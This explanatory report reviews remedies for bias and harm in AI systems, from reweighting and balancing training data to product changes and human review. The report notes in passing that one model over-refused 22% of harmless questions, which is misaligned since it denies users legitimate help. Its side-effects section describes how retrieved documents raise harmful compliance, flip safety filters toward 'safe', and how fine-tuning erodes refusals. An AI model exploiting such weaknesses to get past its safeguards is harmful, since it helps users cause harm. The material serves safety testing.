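With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered generator also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a problem, though the post includes no figures for the pictures themselves. The weights undid only the filter's effect, so the original skew towards male chief executives remained. No weight could have restored a kind of picture that the filter had removed completely.

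### Balancing pictures and captions

A more ambitious approach also tries to correct the original skew. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and is part of many image systems. They trained more than 150 models, most on a billion picture-caption pairs, and measured two problems. One was a general preference for "man" or "woman" when a picture gave no reason for either. The other was an association between gender and occupation, such as matching "nurse" more readily with women.

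The algorithm gave each pair a weight, then sampled the data so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer predicted occupation. This removed about 10% of the pairs and reduced both problems. The general preference depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only 10% of its training, while the association with occupations depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A developer can therefore correct a general preference by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data, but should balance the data from the start to weaken an association.

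Balancing gender within each occupation may also leave indirect links between the two. Cockpits look like machinery, so if other pictures link machinery with men, the model may still link pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried removing the links between gender and many such objects. This further reduced the general preference but corrected occupations less effectively, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

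Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP, a newer type of model, on better-quality data. Given a picture of a man and one of a woman, the model had to choose which person had a particular job. For the most skewed job, the difference between its chances of picking the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied photographs. With a difference of 29.9 points, the model still picks one gender about 65% of the time. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

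Balancing had mixed effects on quality because it removed many pictures of people. The CLIP models became better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, a task that often uses pictures of people. The SigLIP model improved slightly at both, so balancing does not always make caption matching worse.

### Links that balancing leaves or creates

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) explains such failures by examining what causes what in the data. It uses the same weights as Kamiran and Calders.

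Balancing the training data worked well in an experiment with handwritten digits. The model had to judge whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and the colour of a strip of red or blue noise across the top of the picture usually indicated the right answer. The model learned to rely on the colour. When colour and digit were unrelated, its accuracy on the worst combination of the two was 38%. Training on balanced data raised this to 83.6%.

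Balancing worked less well when the pictures contained another clue. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was related to both the colour and the digit, then balanced only colour and digit. Accuracy for the worst combination was 55.5%. A company that balances sex and hiring could make the same mistake if its CVs also record career breaks, which may be related to both.

Rebalancing had a similar limit on a dataset of celebrity photographs. About half of the women in the dataset had blond hair, compared with about 7% of the men, so a model trained to detect blond hair could use gender as a shortcut. Balancing the data raised the model's accuracy for the worst combination of gender and hair colour from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%. Penalising differences between men and women during training on the original data almost equalised the error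 rates, but accuracy for the worst combination was only 14.6%. The researchers took this as a sign that some other factor was linked to both gender and hair colour.

Balancing can also create a link between sex and skill that did not exist before. Suppose half of the logistics company's 60 male applicants and half of its 40 female applicants were skilled. The company hired all 30 skilled men and 10 unskilled men, but only 10 of the 20 skilled women and no unskilled women. The next table applies the weights calculated earlier.

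| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled share before weighting | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Skilled share after weighting | 22.5 of 60 (37.5%) | 26.7 of 40 (66.7%) |

Skill and sex were unrelated in the original records, but women are more skilled on average in the reweighted data, because the largest weights go to hired women, who were all skilled, and rejected men, who were all unskilled. If the company then penalises the model for giving men and women different average scores, it discourages the model from using skill, which the same penalty on the original data would not have done.

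Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict when they predicted whether readers would rate Amazon reviews as helpful. The penalty made a model trained on the original data more reliable when they changed an irrelevant feature of the text, but a moderate penalty made a model trained on balanced data less reliable. CVs are like reviews in that a recruiter reads the text before deciding, whereas a person chooses a digit before drawing it. The researchers advise against balancing by default, and a company that combines balancing with another fairness technique should test each separately first.

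### Gender-swapped sentences

Developers of language models can add counterfactual examples to the training data, which are copies of existing sentences with only the demographic group mentioned changed. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of changing "the guy programmed at his computer" to "the woman programmed at her computer". Training on both sentences weakens the model's association between programming and men.

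*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested data rebalancing in small language models by adding, before pretraining, a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This enlarged the training text by about 59%. The models learned some features of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and the steady growth in bias seen in ordinary training did not occur. Adding the same number of duplicated random sentences slowed learning in the same way but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the swaps rather than the extra text.

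Simply swapping gendered words can produce sentences nobody would write, such as "he was pregnant with twins". *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) warns that unrealistic examples can make a model worse at language in general. Its method has a large model write more varied and plausible contexts, then discards examples that the smaller model being corrected scores as low quality. In tests, this reduced gender bias without reducing the smaller model's language ability.

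Rebalancing early seems to matter for language models too. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models, including some trained on 25 different mixtures of data. Biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level stayed stable through the later stages, though some types shifted slightly. This is a good reason to balance data before pretraining, but it is weaker evidence against correcting a finished model, because ordinary later training may not have been aimed at these biases.

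Developers still can't calculate how much they need to rebalance their training data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) asks what share of women the data should contain for a model's output to match US labour statistics. No study has traced the effect of that share through every stage of training, and each stage could strengthen or weaken the original skew.

### Synthetic data

A company with few real examples of a group can use a language model to generate more. *FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) reports that training on its synthetic patient records reduced bias related to a sensitive attribute by 70% compared with training on real records.

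Such gains depend on how accurately the generator represents the group. If the logistics company has CVs from five women drivers and generates 500 more, the new CVs can only recombine what is in those five with what the generator learned elsewhere, including stereotypes. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) studies how skewed examples in a prompt affect the records a model generates, including when attackers skew them on purpose. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) develops a theory of how to divide synthetic examples between groups when the generator makes errors, a case where adding the same number to every group is not necessarily best.

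The generator's own bias can also override balanced starting examples. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a model generate text from examples over three rounds, using each round's output as the examples for the next. Text that began with little gender bias became 36% more biased, while text that began with a lot became 26% less biased, as both moved towards the model's usual level. Cleaning the first set of examples would therefore help only temporarily.

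Adding gender-swapped versions of the text worked better, reducing bias in a later task by 91% on average. However, a measure based on the similarity of embeddings rated the same text as more biased, so a company that relied on that measure would have rejected the most effective remedy.

Repeatedly training models on synthetic text may be riskier than repeatedly prompting one model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes growing bias in models trained this way on biographies. Some professions had about 1,000 biographies and others more than 100,000, so the researchers first cut every profession to the same number, leaving 27,752 biographies in total. This ruled out unequal numbers of biographies per profession as the cause, but random sampling within each profession does not equalise the numbers of men and women.

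A company that trains on weighted or synthetic CVs should still test the ranking on real, unaltered ones, as Kamiran and Calders did with their census records.

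## Changing the product instead of the model

If the CV ranking is still unfair to older applicants after the logistics company has rebalanced its data, the company can stop ranking CVs by machine. Product redesign is usually faster than retraining and doesn't require access to the weights. But it may hide a defect that someone should repair, or deprive people of a useful service that never harmed them.

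### Five kinds of change

| Change | In the recruitment assistant | A good remedy when | An evasion when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a function | Stop ranking CVs | No automated answer is acceptable, or errors are grave and nobody can yet prevent them | The company could repair the fault but stops trying |
| Narrow its scope | Answer questions about interviews but not visas | The system can recognise the risky cases in advance | The people it excludes have nowhere else to go |
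| Return a choice to the user | Ask the marketing department who should appear in an advert | Several answers are acceptable and the user knows which one fits | The user lacks the time or knowledge to choose |
| Add a check by a person | Have a recruiter review every rejection | The reviewer has the time, information and authority to overrule the system | The reviewer approves nearly everything and takes the blame |
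| Change how output is shown | Put the visa policy next to the answer | The user can check the answer and has a reason to | A warning replaces a correction that the company could make |

How a company carries out a product change often determines whether it is a remedy or an evasion. For example, a recruiter may notice a good applicant ranked near the bottom if they read each CV before seeing its rank, but probably won't if they have only a few seconds to approve a finished list.

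### Twitter stops cropping photographs

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photographs automatically so that more posts would fit on a screen. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each part of a photograph, and Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted pictures with two faces and complained that the crop favoured the lighter-skinned person.

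Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its own analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. It had compared 200 pairs of pictures for each combination of groups. That sample size gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small preference.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a larger test for the company, with 10,000 pairs for each comparison and a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. A neutral model would choose each group half the time, but this one chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54%, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the model chose the women in 63.5% of pairs.

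Twitter made the problem worse by always centring the crop on the higher-scoring face, even though two faces often scored almost the same. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, everyone who posted that photograph would get a crop centred on the first face. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores would have reduced this effect, but crops of the same photograph would then have varied.

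Yee and colleagues argue that equal treatment on average would not have been enough. Cropping a Black person out of a picture of software engineers means something different from cropping one out of a picture of criminals, and the model can't take that difference into account. Users had also complained of crops that centred on women's bodies. In Twitter's sample, about three crops in 100 missed the head, for men and women alike, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. People who see a crop of a woman's chest don't know that a shirt number caused it, so the crop can still demean the woman.

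Balancing race and gender would also have left other preferences in place. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested the algorithm on pictures of household objects and rooms and found that it favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* looked for body-centred crops in full-length photographs taken in front of logo-covered backdrops, where text can easily draw the crop away from the face.

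Yee and colleagues considered letting users choose among several suggested crops, letting them mark the point that mattered, and not cropping at all. Choosing a crop takes effort, while uncropped photographs take up more space and can be hard to read if they are very wide or tall. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on its phone apps and giving the person posting a preview. Twitter concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people."

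Twitter reported positive feedback but did not publish a measure of the harm after the change. It hardly needed one for photographs shown in full, because the algorithm could no longer cut anybody out of them. Withdrawal was a good remedy here because users lost little and there was no correct crop for a better model to produce.

### When withdrawal hides a defect

Google Photos is a harder case. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 Wired tested the app on more than 40,000 pictures and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, though the collection contained them. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

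Removing the label stopped the app from repeating that insult, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at recognising Black people. It also stops users from searching for their photos of gorillas. Google had good reason to be cautious, because even a classifier that made this mistake with only one face in ten million would insult 100 people in a billion pictures. That risk justifies blocking the label quickly, but it is a weaker reason to keep it blocked for eight years, especially if the app could ask users to confirm the label before applying it.

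Apple's pause was shorter. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI summary of its news alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put its other notification summaries in italics. Readers lost little, because they still received the publishers' headlines. Later that year Apple brought the news summaries back for users who chose them, with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

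The pause prevented new false summaries of news alerts while it lasted. Its long-term effect is uncertain because Apple did not give an error rate when it brought the summaries back. They may have become more accurate, or Apple may have left more of the checking to readers. The effect of Google's decision to let Gemini generate pictures of people again was similarly hard to judge from outside.

Google's response to errors in its AI health overviews was narrower. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without the context patients need to interpret their results. Google removed the summaries for some questions about these tests, but reworded questions could still produce them. Like the filter on people's names in ChatGPT, this blocked particular wordings rather than fixing the error. It protected people who typed the blocked questions,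 but there is no public measure of how many others received the same misleading answer.

A company can more easily defend withdrawing a function if it explains what would have to improve before the function returns and offers another way to do the task. Apple's readers had the original headlines, and a patient who gets no overview still has ordinary search results, but people searching Google Photos for gorillas had to scroll through their pictures.

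### A short treatment list in Utah

Narrowing a system's scope works best when the dangerous cases are easy to identify. Utah is testing this approach in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026. An app from Nolla Health examines pictures of a patient's face, collects clinical information and prescribes acne treatment without an office visit. The price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

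The app can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment.

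These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do without making the model any better at diagnosis. The wrong cream may irritate a patient's skin or leave the acne untreated, but a mistake can't put the patient on isotretinoin. The exclusions are not perfect, because a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant can't report it.

Physicians also check the prescriptions, though published accounts of the process differ.

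| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | The app prescribes for 500 patients, with daily review afterwards | Weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

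The FAQ also requires at least 95% agreement between the app and physicians, and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases", before a pilot can apply for the second stage. The reference to hundreds of cases is hard to reconcile with a first stage of only 100 patients.

Even hundreds of cases may include few patients whom the app should refuse. If there are 15 such patients among 300 users, an app that misses one in ten of them would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time, and so appear flawless. Sampling prescriptions later has a similar weakness. If five of 1,000 prescriptions are seriously wrong and physicians review a random 10%, they have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

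Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the app's choice. Outside checks are important because one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is also Nolla's chief medical advisor, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. In its FAQ, Utah promises independent audits and requires a return to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

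The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from excluding its liability for medical harm in its terms of service, which makes it harder for the company to use the pilot to shift the risk to patients. The contract does not settle whether the app needs federal approval as a medical device, a question the law professor Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology.

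An earlier Utah pilot shows how a state can adjust such limits. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions that a physician has already written, and in July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Physicians originally had to approve each of the chatbot's first 250 prescriptions in advance. The state now requires this for the first 250 in each group of medicines, so good results with one group can't qualify another. It has also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

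The acne pilot is too new to show whether patients come to more or less harm than they would with ordinary care. A fair comparison would also have to include people who would otherwise go untreated. Nolla argues that its app will help people who have little access to a doctor.

### Two translations instead of one

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because the pronoun "o" has no gender. No amount of training could fully resolve this ambiguity. Google Translate used to show one translation, which often followed a stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In December 2018 it began showing both a feminine and a masculine version for some translations.

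The original method identified sentences that did not specify a gender, generated masculine and feminine translations separately and checked that they differed only in gender. They often differed in other ways too, so the system failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a better method. The system first produces an ordinary translation. If that translation adds a gender the original didn't specify, a second model rewrites it with the other gender, and the system checks that nothing else has changed.

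Google measured how often a translation chose a gender that was absent from the source sentence. A fall from 90% of sentences to 45% would count as a 50% reduction. For Turkish to English, the original method reduced the rate by 60% and the newer one by 95%. When the newer system showed two versions, doing so was correct 97% of the time.

These figures come from Google itself, and they measure the translations, not the effect on readers. But offering alternative translations addresses the cause of the harm directly, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to choose a pronoun. This is better than a hidden default because a user who knows the doctor can pick the right version, and one who doesn't can see that the original doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

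The remedy is harder to apply to longer texts. A report that mentions ten people of unspecified gender has 1,024 possible combinations of "he" and "she", too many to show. If the recruitment assistant translates a reference from Turkish and passes it straight to the CV ranking, there is no user to choose the pronoun. The company could then use "they" or leave gender out of the translation.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

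A human check can help only if the reviewer notices the system's mistakes, and experiments show that even experts often miss them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were wrong for 12 of the scans.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
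|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still gave the right answer for fewer than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. The experiment took place outside normal clinical work, with far more errors than a good system would make. In real use, errors may be harder to catch because reviewers rarely see them.

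Reviewers can also adopt a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. If the logistics company has a recruiter review an unfair ranking, it may still get much the same shortlist.

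Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them recognise bad scores.

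Broader evidence suggests that review works best when the person is better at the task than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen results when the AI was better. A recruiter who knows the warehouse may therefore add more than a temporary worker who has only the CV and the score.

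Reviewers also need enough time to check each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors' sign-off was a formality, because nobody can read a medical record in that time.

Laws that require a human reviewer can encourage such formalities. New York City makes employers disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audits, but *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports critics' objection that companies can add a reviewer without changing much. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that they can make faulty systems seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to show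 that oversight works before they rely on it.

The logistics company could do this by mixing invented CVs into a recruiter's work and giving some strong ones low ranks. If the recruiter corrects 20 of 50 such errors, review catches about 40%. At that rate, if the ranking wrongly rejects 100 real applicants a month, about 60 would stay rejected. Having recruiters judge some CVs before they see the ranking would also show how much the ranking influences them.

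### Showing sources and uncertainty

Changing how an answer looks leaves the user to decide whether to trust it. The aim is for people to rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. A warning that makes them distrust all answers equally doesn't achieve this.

Wording that expresses uncertainty can help users. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. These phrases should appear with answers that are likely to be wrong, because a model that sounds unsure about everything would also discourage people from using its correct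 answers.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is more precise. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues found that people who researched cars with an AI search tool finished faster than those who used ordinary search and did about as well on routine questions, but often accepted the tool's mistakes. Colouring parts of the answer according to the model's confidence helped people notice the errors. The colouring can't help with errors the model is confident about.

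The evidence on showing users sources is mixed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. But in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues found that citations increased trust even when they were random, though trust fell when participants checked them.

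Both results are plausible if sources help people who open them and mislead people who don't. Most people don't seem to open them. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Models also cite sources that do not support their claims, so a link alone is weak protection.

The recruitment assistant could instead show the relevant sentence of the visa policy next to its answer. An applicant would then see "drivers only" without opening a document. This would not help if the search found the wrong policy, and the company should still correct any error it already knows about.

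### How often companies change the product

Public records suggest that companies respond to incidents with statements much more often than with changes to the product. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. One incident could have several responses.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement from those responsible | 541 | 51.04% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.42% |
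| Change to design or development | 112 | 10.57% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.13% |
| Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4.43% |

The statements include denials and justifications as well as apologies. A design change may also be a model change, so the 10.57% does not measure product redesign alone. Xiao and colleagues add that discontinued features sometimes return in modified form.

The real rates could be higher, because companies can change a product without announcing it. But the repository favours publicised incidents, which may put more pressure on companies to respond. A language model sorted the incidents, and its decisions about responses matched human ones 87% of the time. Errors matter most for the rare categories. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinuation in 1% of the other incidents, about ten of the 47 recorded discontinuations would be false.

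*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counts statements differently and finds far fewer. In another repository, the AI Incident Database, only 48 of 962 incidents (5%) had a report tagged as a response. Editors began looking for official responses only in 2023, and a response has to acknowledge the incident directly, so companies may have made statements that the 5% doesn't include.

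The newer taxonomy by Popchanovska and colleagues, drawn from 9,705 entries in three repositories, seems to show more restrictions. Depending on the repository, 19.5% to 25.2% of classified entries mentioned a restriction or withdrawal, and 3.3% to 4.4% mentioned denial or avoidance. These percentages exclude 2,803 entries in which the language model found no response. Including them would lower the share with a restriction to between 14% and 18%. The category is also broader than discontinuation, since it includes temporary pauses and limits on use in one country.

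The labels reflect what news articles reported and don't measure whether a remedy worked, and some are wrong. One entry about ChatGPT's false murder story has a restriction label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's pause of its news summaries. Two entries about error-filled AI articles at the technology site CNET lack that label, although CNET's owner had paused the articles. CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

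## Side effects and combinations of remedies

A remedy for one harm can worsen another. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, which also led to historically inaccurate images. Retrieval, a usual remedy for false answers, can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, and the retrieved documents can change how a filter classifies text. Fine-tuning, another usual remedy, can weaken a model's refusals even when the training questions are harmless.

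### Retrieval and harmful requests

A manager at the logistics company might ask the recruitment assistant how to screen out older applicants without getting caught. The model refuses when it has no documents to draw on, but if retrieval supplies the company's equality policy, which describes unlawful ways of rejecting people, the model may turn that description into advice.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that adding retrieved text greatly increased unsafe answers in most of the eleven models tested. The researchers asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Unsafe paragraphs explain only part of this increase, because the rate was still 7.9% when all five were safe. With safe paragraphs, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6%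 to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The models sometimes repurposed safe documents, as when one turned a page on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. At other times they added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well here because it rarely includes summarising documents. They also found that a low rate of unsafe answers can be misleading, since Gemma 7B seemed safe with retrieval but refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

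*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether the content of the documents matters or just the extra text. Five small open models received documents that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained them. With documents on the same topic but without the answer, three models gave harmful answers at about their usual rate or less often, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed a larger increase. In one case, Qwen stated that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory. Unrelated documents made all five models safer, partly because the models declined to answer for lack of information.

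Retrieving a web page can make a model more likely to help with a harmful request, even if the page warns against the harmful act. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had models fetch a web page before answering a harmful request, then scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score for eight open models was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an irrelevant page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the harmful act and 2.91 with a page that enabled it.

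These two studies found similar results for the three models they share, although they seem to disagree about documents that don't contain the harmful answer. The side effect depends heavily on the model. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, an opposing page raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 and Llama 3.1 8B's only from 1.76 to 1.93, while Gemma 3 12B's fell slightly.

The effect is smaller in some commercial models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are now several releases old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, so a company that uses a newer one should test it with retrieval on and off. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety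 in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that documents containing some harmful text can also make a model refuse reasonable requests, so the test should include harmless questions.

### Retrieval and fairness

Retrieval can also change how biased a model's answers are. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) found in *No Free Lunch* that retrieval could make answers less fair even when the document collection contained no biased examples. The documents seemed to make the models more confident, so they chose "I do not know" less often and a biased answer more often.

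The effect of retrieval on stereotyping seems to depend on model size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences. The table shows how often they agreed without web pages and with pages retrieved by matching either keywords or embeddings.

| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
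| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |

Retrieval made the two smaller Llama models much worse and the other two models better. But GPT-4o mini still agreed with stereotypes almost as often as Llama 3 8B did at its worst, so an improvement doesn't mean a model is fair.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found the opposite effect in Llama 3 8B. Retrieval reduced its overall bias score from 2.72 to about 2.3, and bias fell in nine of ten categories. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for its opinion of a stereotype, while Parihar and Cheng mainly measured its preference for stereotyped wording over the alternative. Retrieval could plausibly affect these differently, so a company should test for bias on the task its assistant does.

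Parihar and Cheng also found that retrieval interacts badly with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning alone hardly changed the score (2.77), but reasoning and retrieval together raised it to between 3.4 and 3.5. Testing each feature separately would not have shown this. They ran each test only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Several fixes look promising. Hu and colleagues got the largest improvement by summarising the documents before the model read them, and Zhang and colleagues report that removing biased passages after the search made small models fairer. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave the search component the opposite bias to the model's, so if a model favoured men, for example, the search would favour passages about women. Summaries do not solve the problem in every case, however. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, models that read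 summaries of web pages still scored 0.58 points higher on harmful compliance than models given no page.

### Documents can change a filter's verdict

A filter may receive the retrieved documents along with the message it checks. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested how this affects five filters, using 6,795 harmful requests and passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the requests, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the filter. In 72% of these cases, a correct verdict became wrong. When the filters checked answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers examined 150 of those changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse.

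A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and further passages added few. The passages seemed to make the filters more likely to return a verdict of "safe". This helped with harmless requests that looked dangerous, where only a third of the changes were for the worse. The shift therefore reduces over-blocking but also lets more harmful requests through.

She and colleagues tried two fixes, with little success. In the one model for which they report it, more reasoning reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced changed verdicts in all five when they checked answers. But when they checked requests, it increased the share of changes that were for the worse in four of the five.

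Newer work has not solved the problem. In 2026 Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a request and a web page together. It flagged 86.1% of the pairs when the request was harmful, but only 35.0% when the request was a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages.

Giving the recruitment assistant's toxicity filter only the applicant's question and the draft reply can avoid most of this difficulty. A separate check that the reply matches company policy still needs the documents.

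### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when none of the training examples is harmful. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 research that found this in models fine-tuned on apparently harmless data. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect when they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and answer general knowledge questions. The next table shows the model's responses to 313 harmful requests and 500 trivia questions.

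| Version | Harmful answers | Correct trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Original model with search | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless questions | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Same, with unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% | 54.6% |
| Same, with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless questions and safety examples | 0.2% | 54.9% |

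The training rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to search more often, including for harmful requests. Blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe documents helped only a little because the model itself had become more willing to answer. Adding 12,204 safety examples to the training almost eliminated harmful answers without reducing accuracy on trivia. The same method worked less well on a model with 3 billion weights, where the share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 63.5% to 15.0%.

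Harmless fine-tuning does not always have this side effect. When Zhan and colleagues trained the model only on harmless questions with a different algorithm, GRPO, it gave harmful answers to 20.0% of the requests, fewer than the original model with search. Their GRPO training used a larger penalty for departing from the original model, which may explain the difference.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes evidence that safety training often acts mainly on the first words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". This may be why refusals are fragile, since a small change to the weights could be enough to undo the training. The logistics company would need to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning its assistant, even if only to make it write more warmly.

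### When a second check helps
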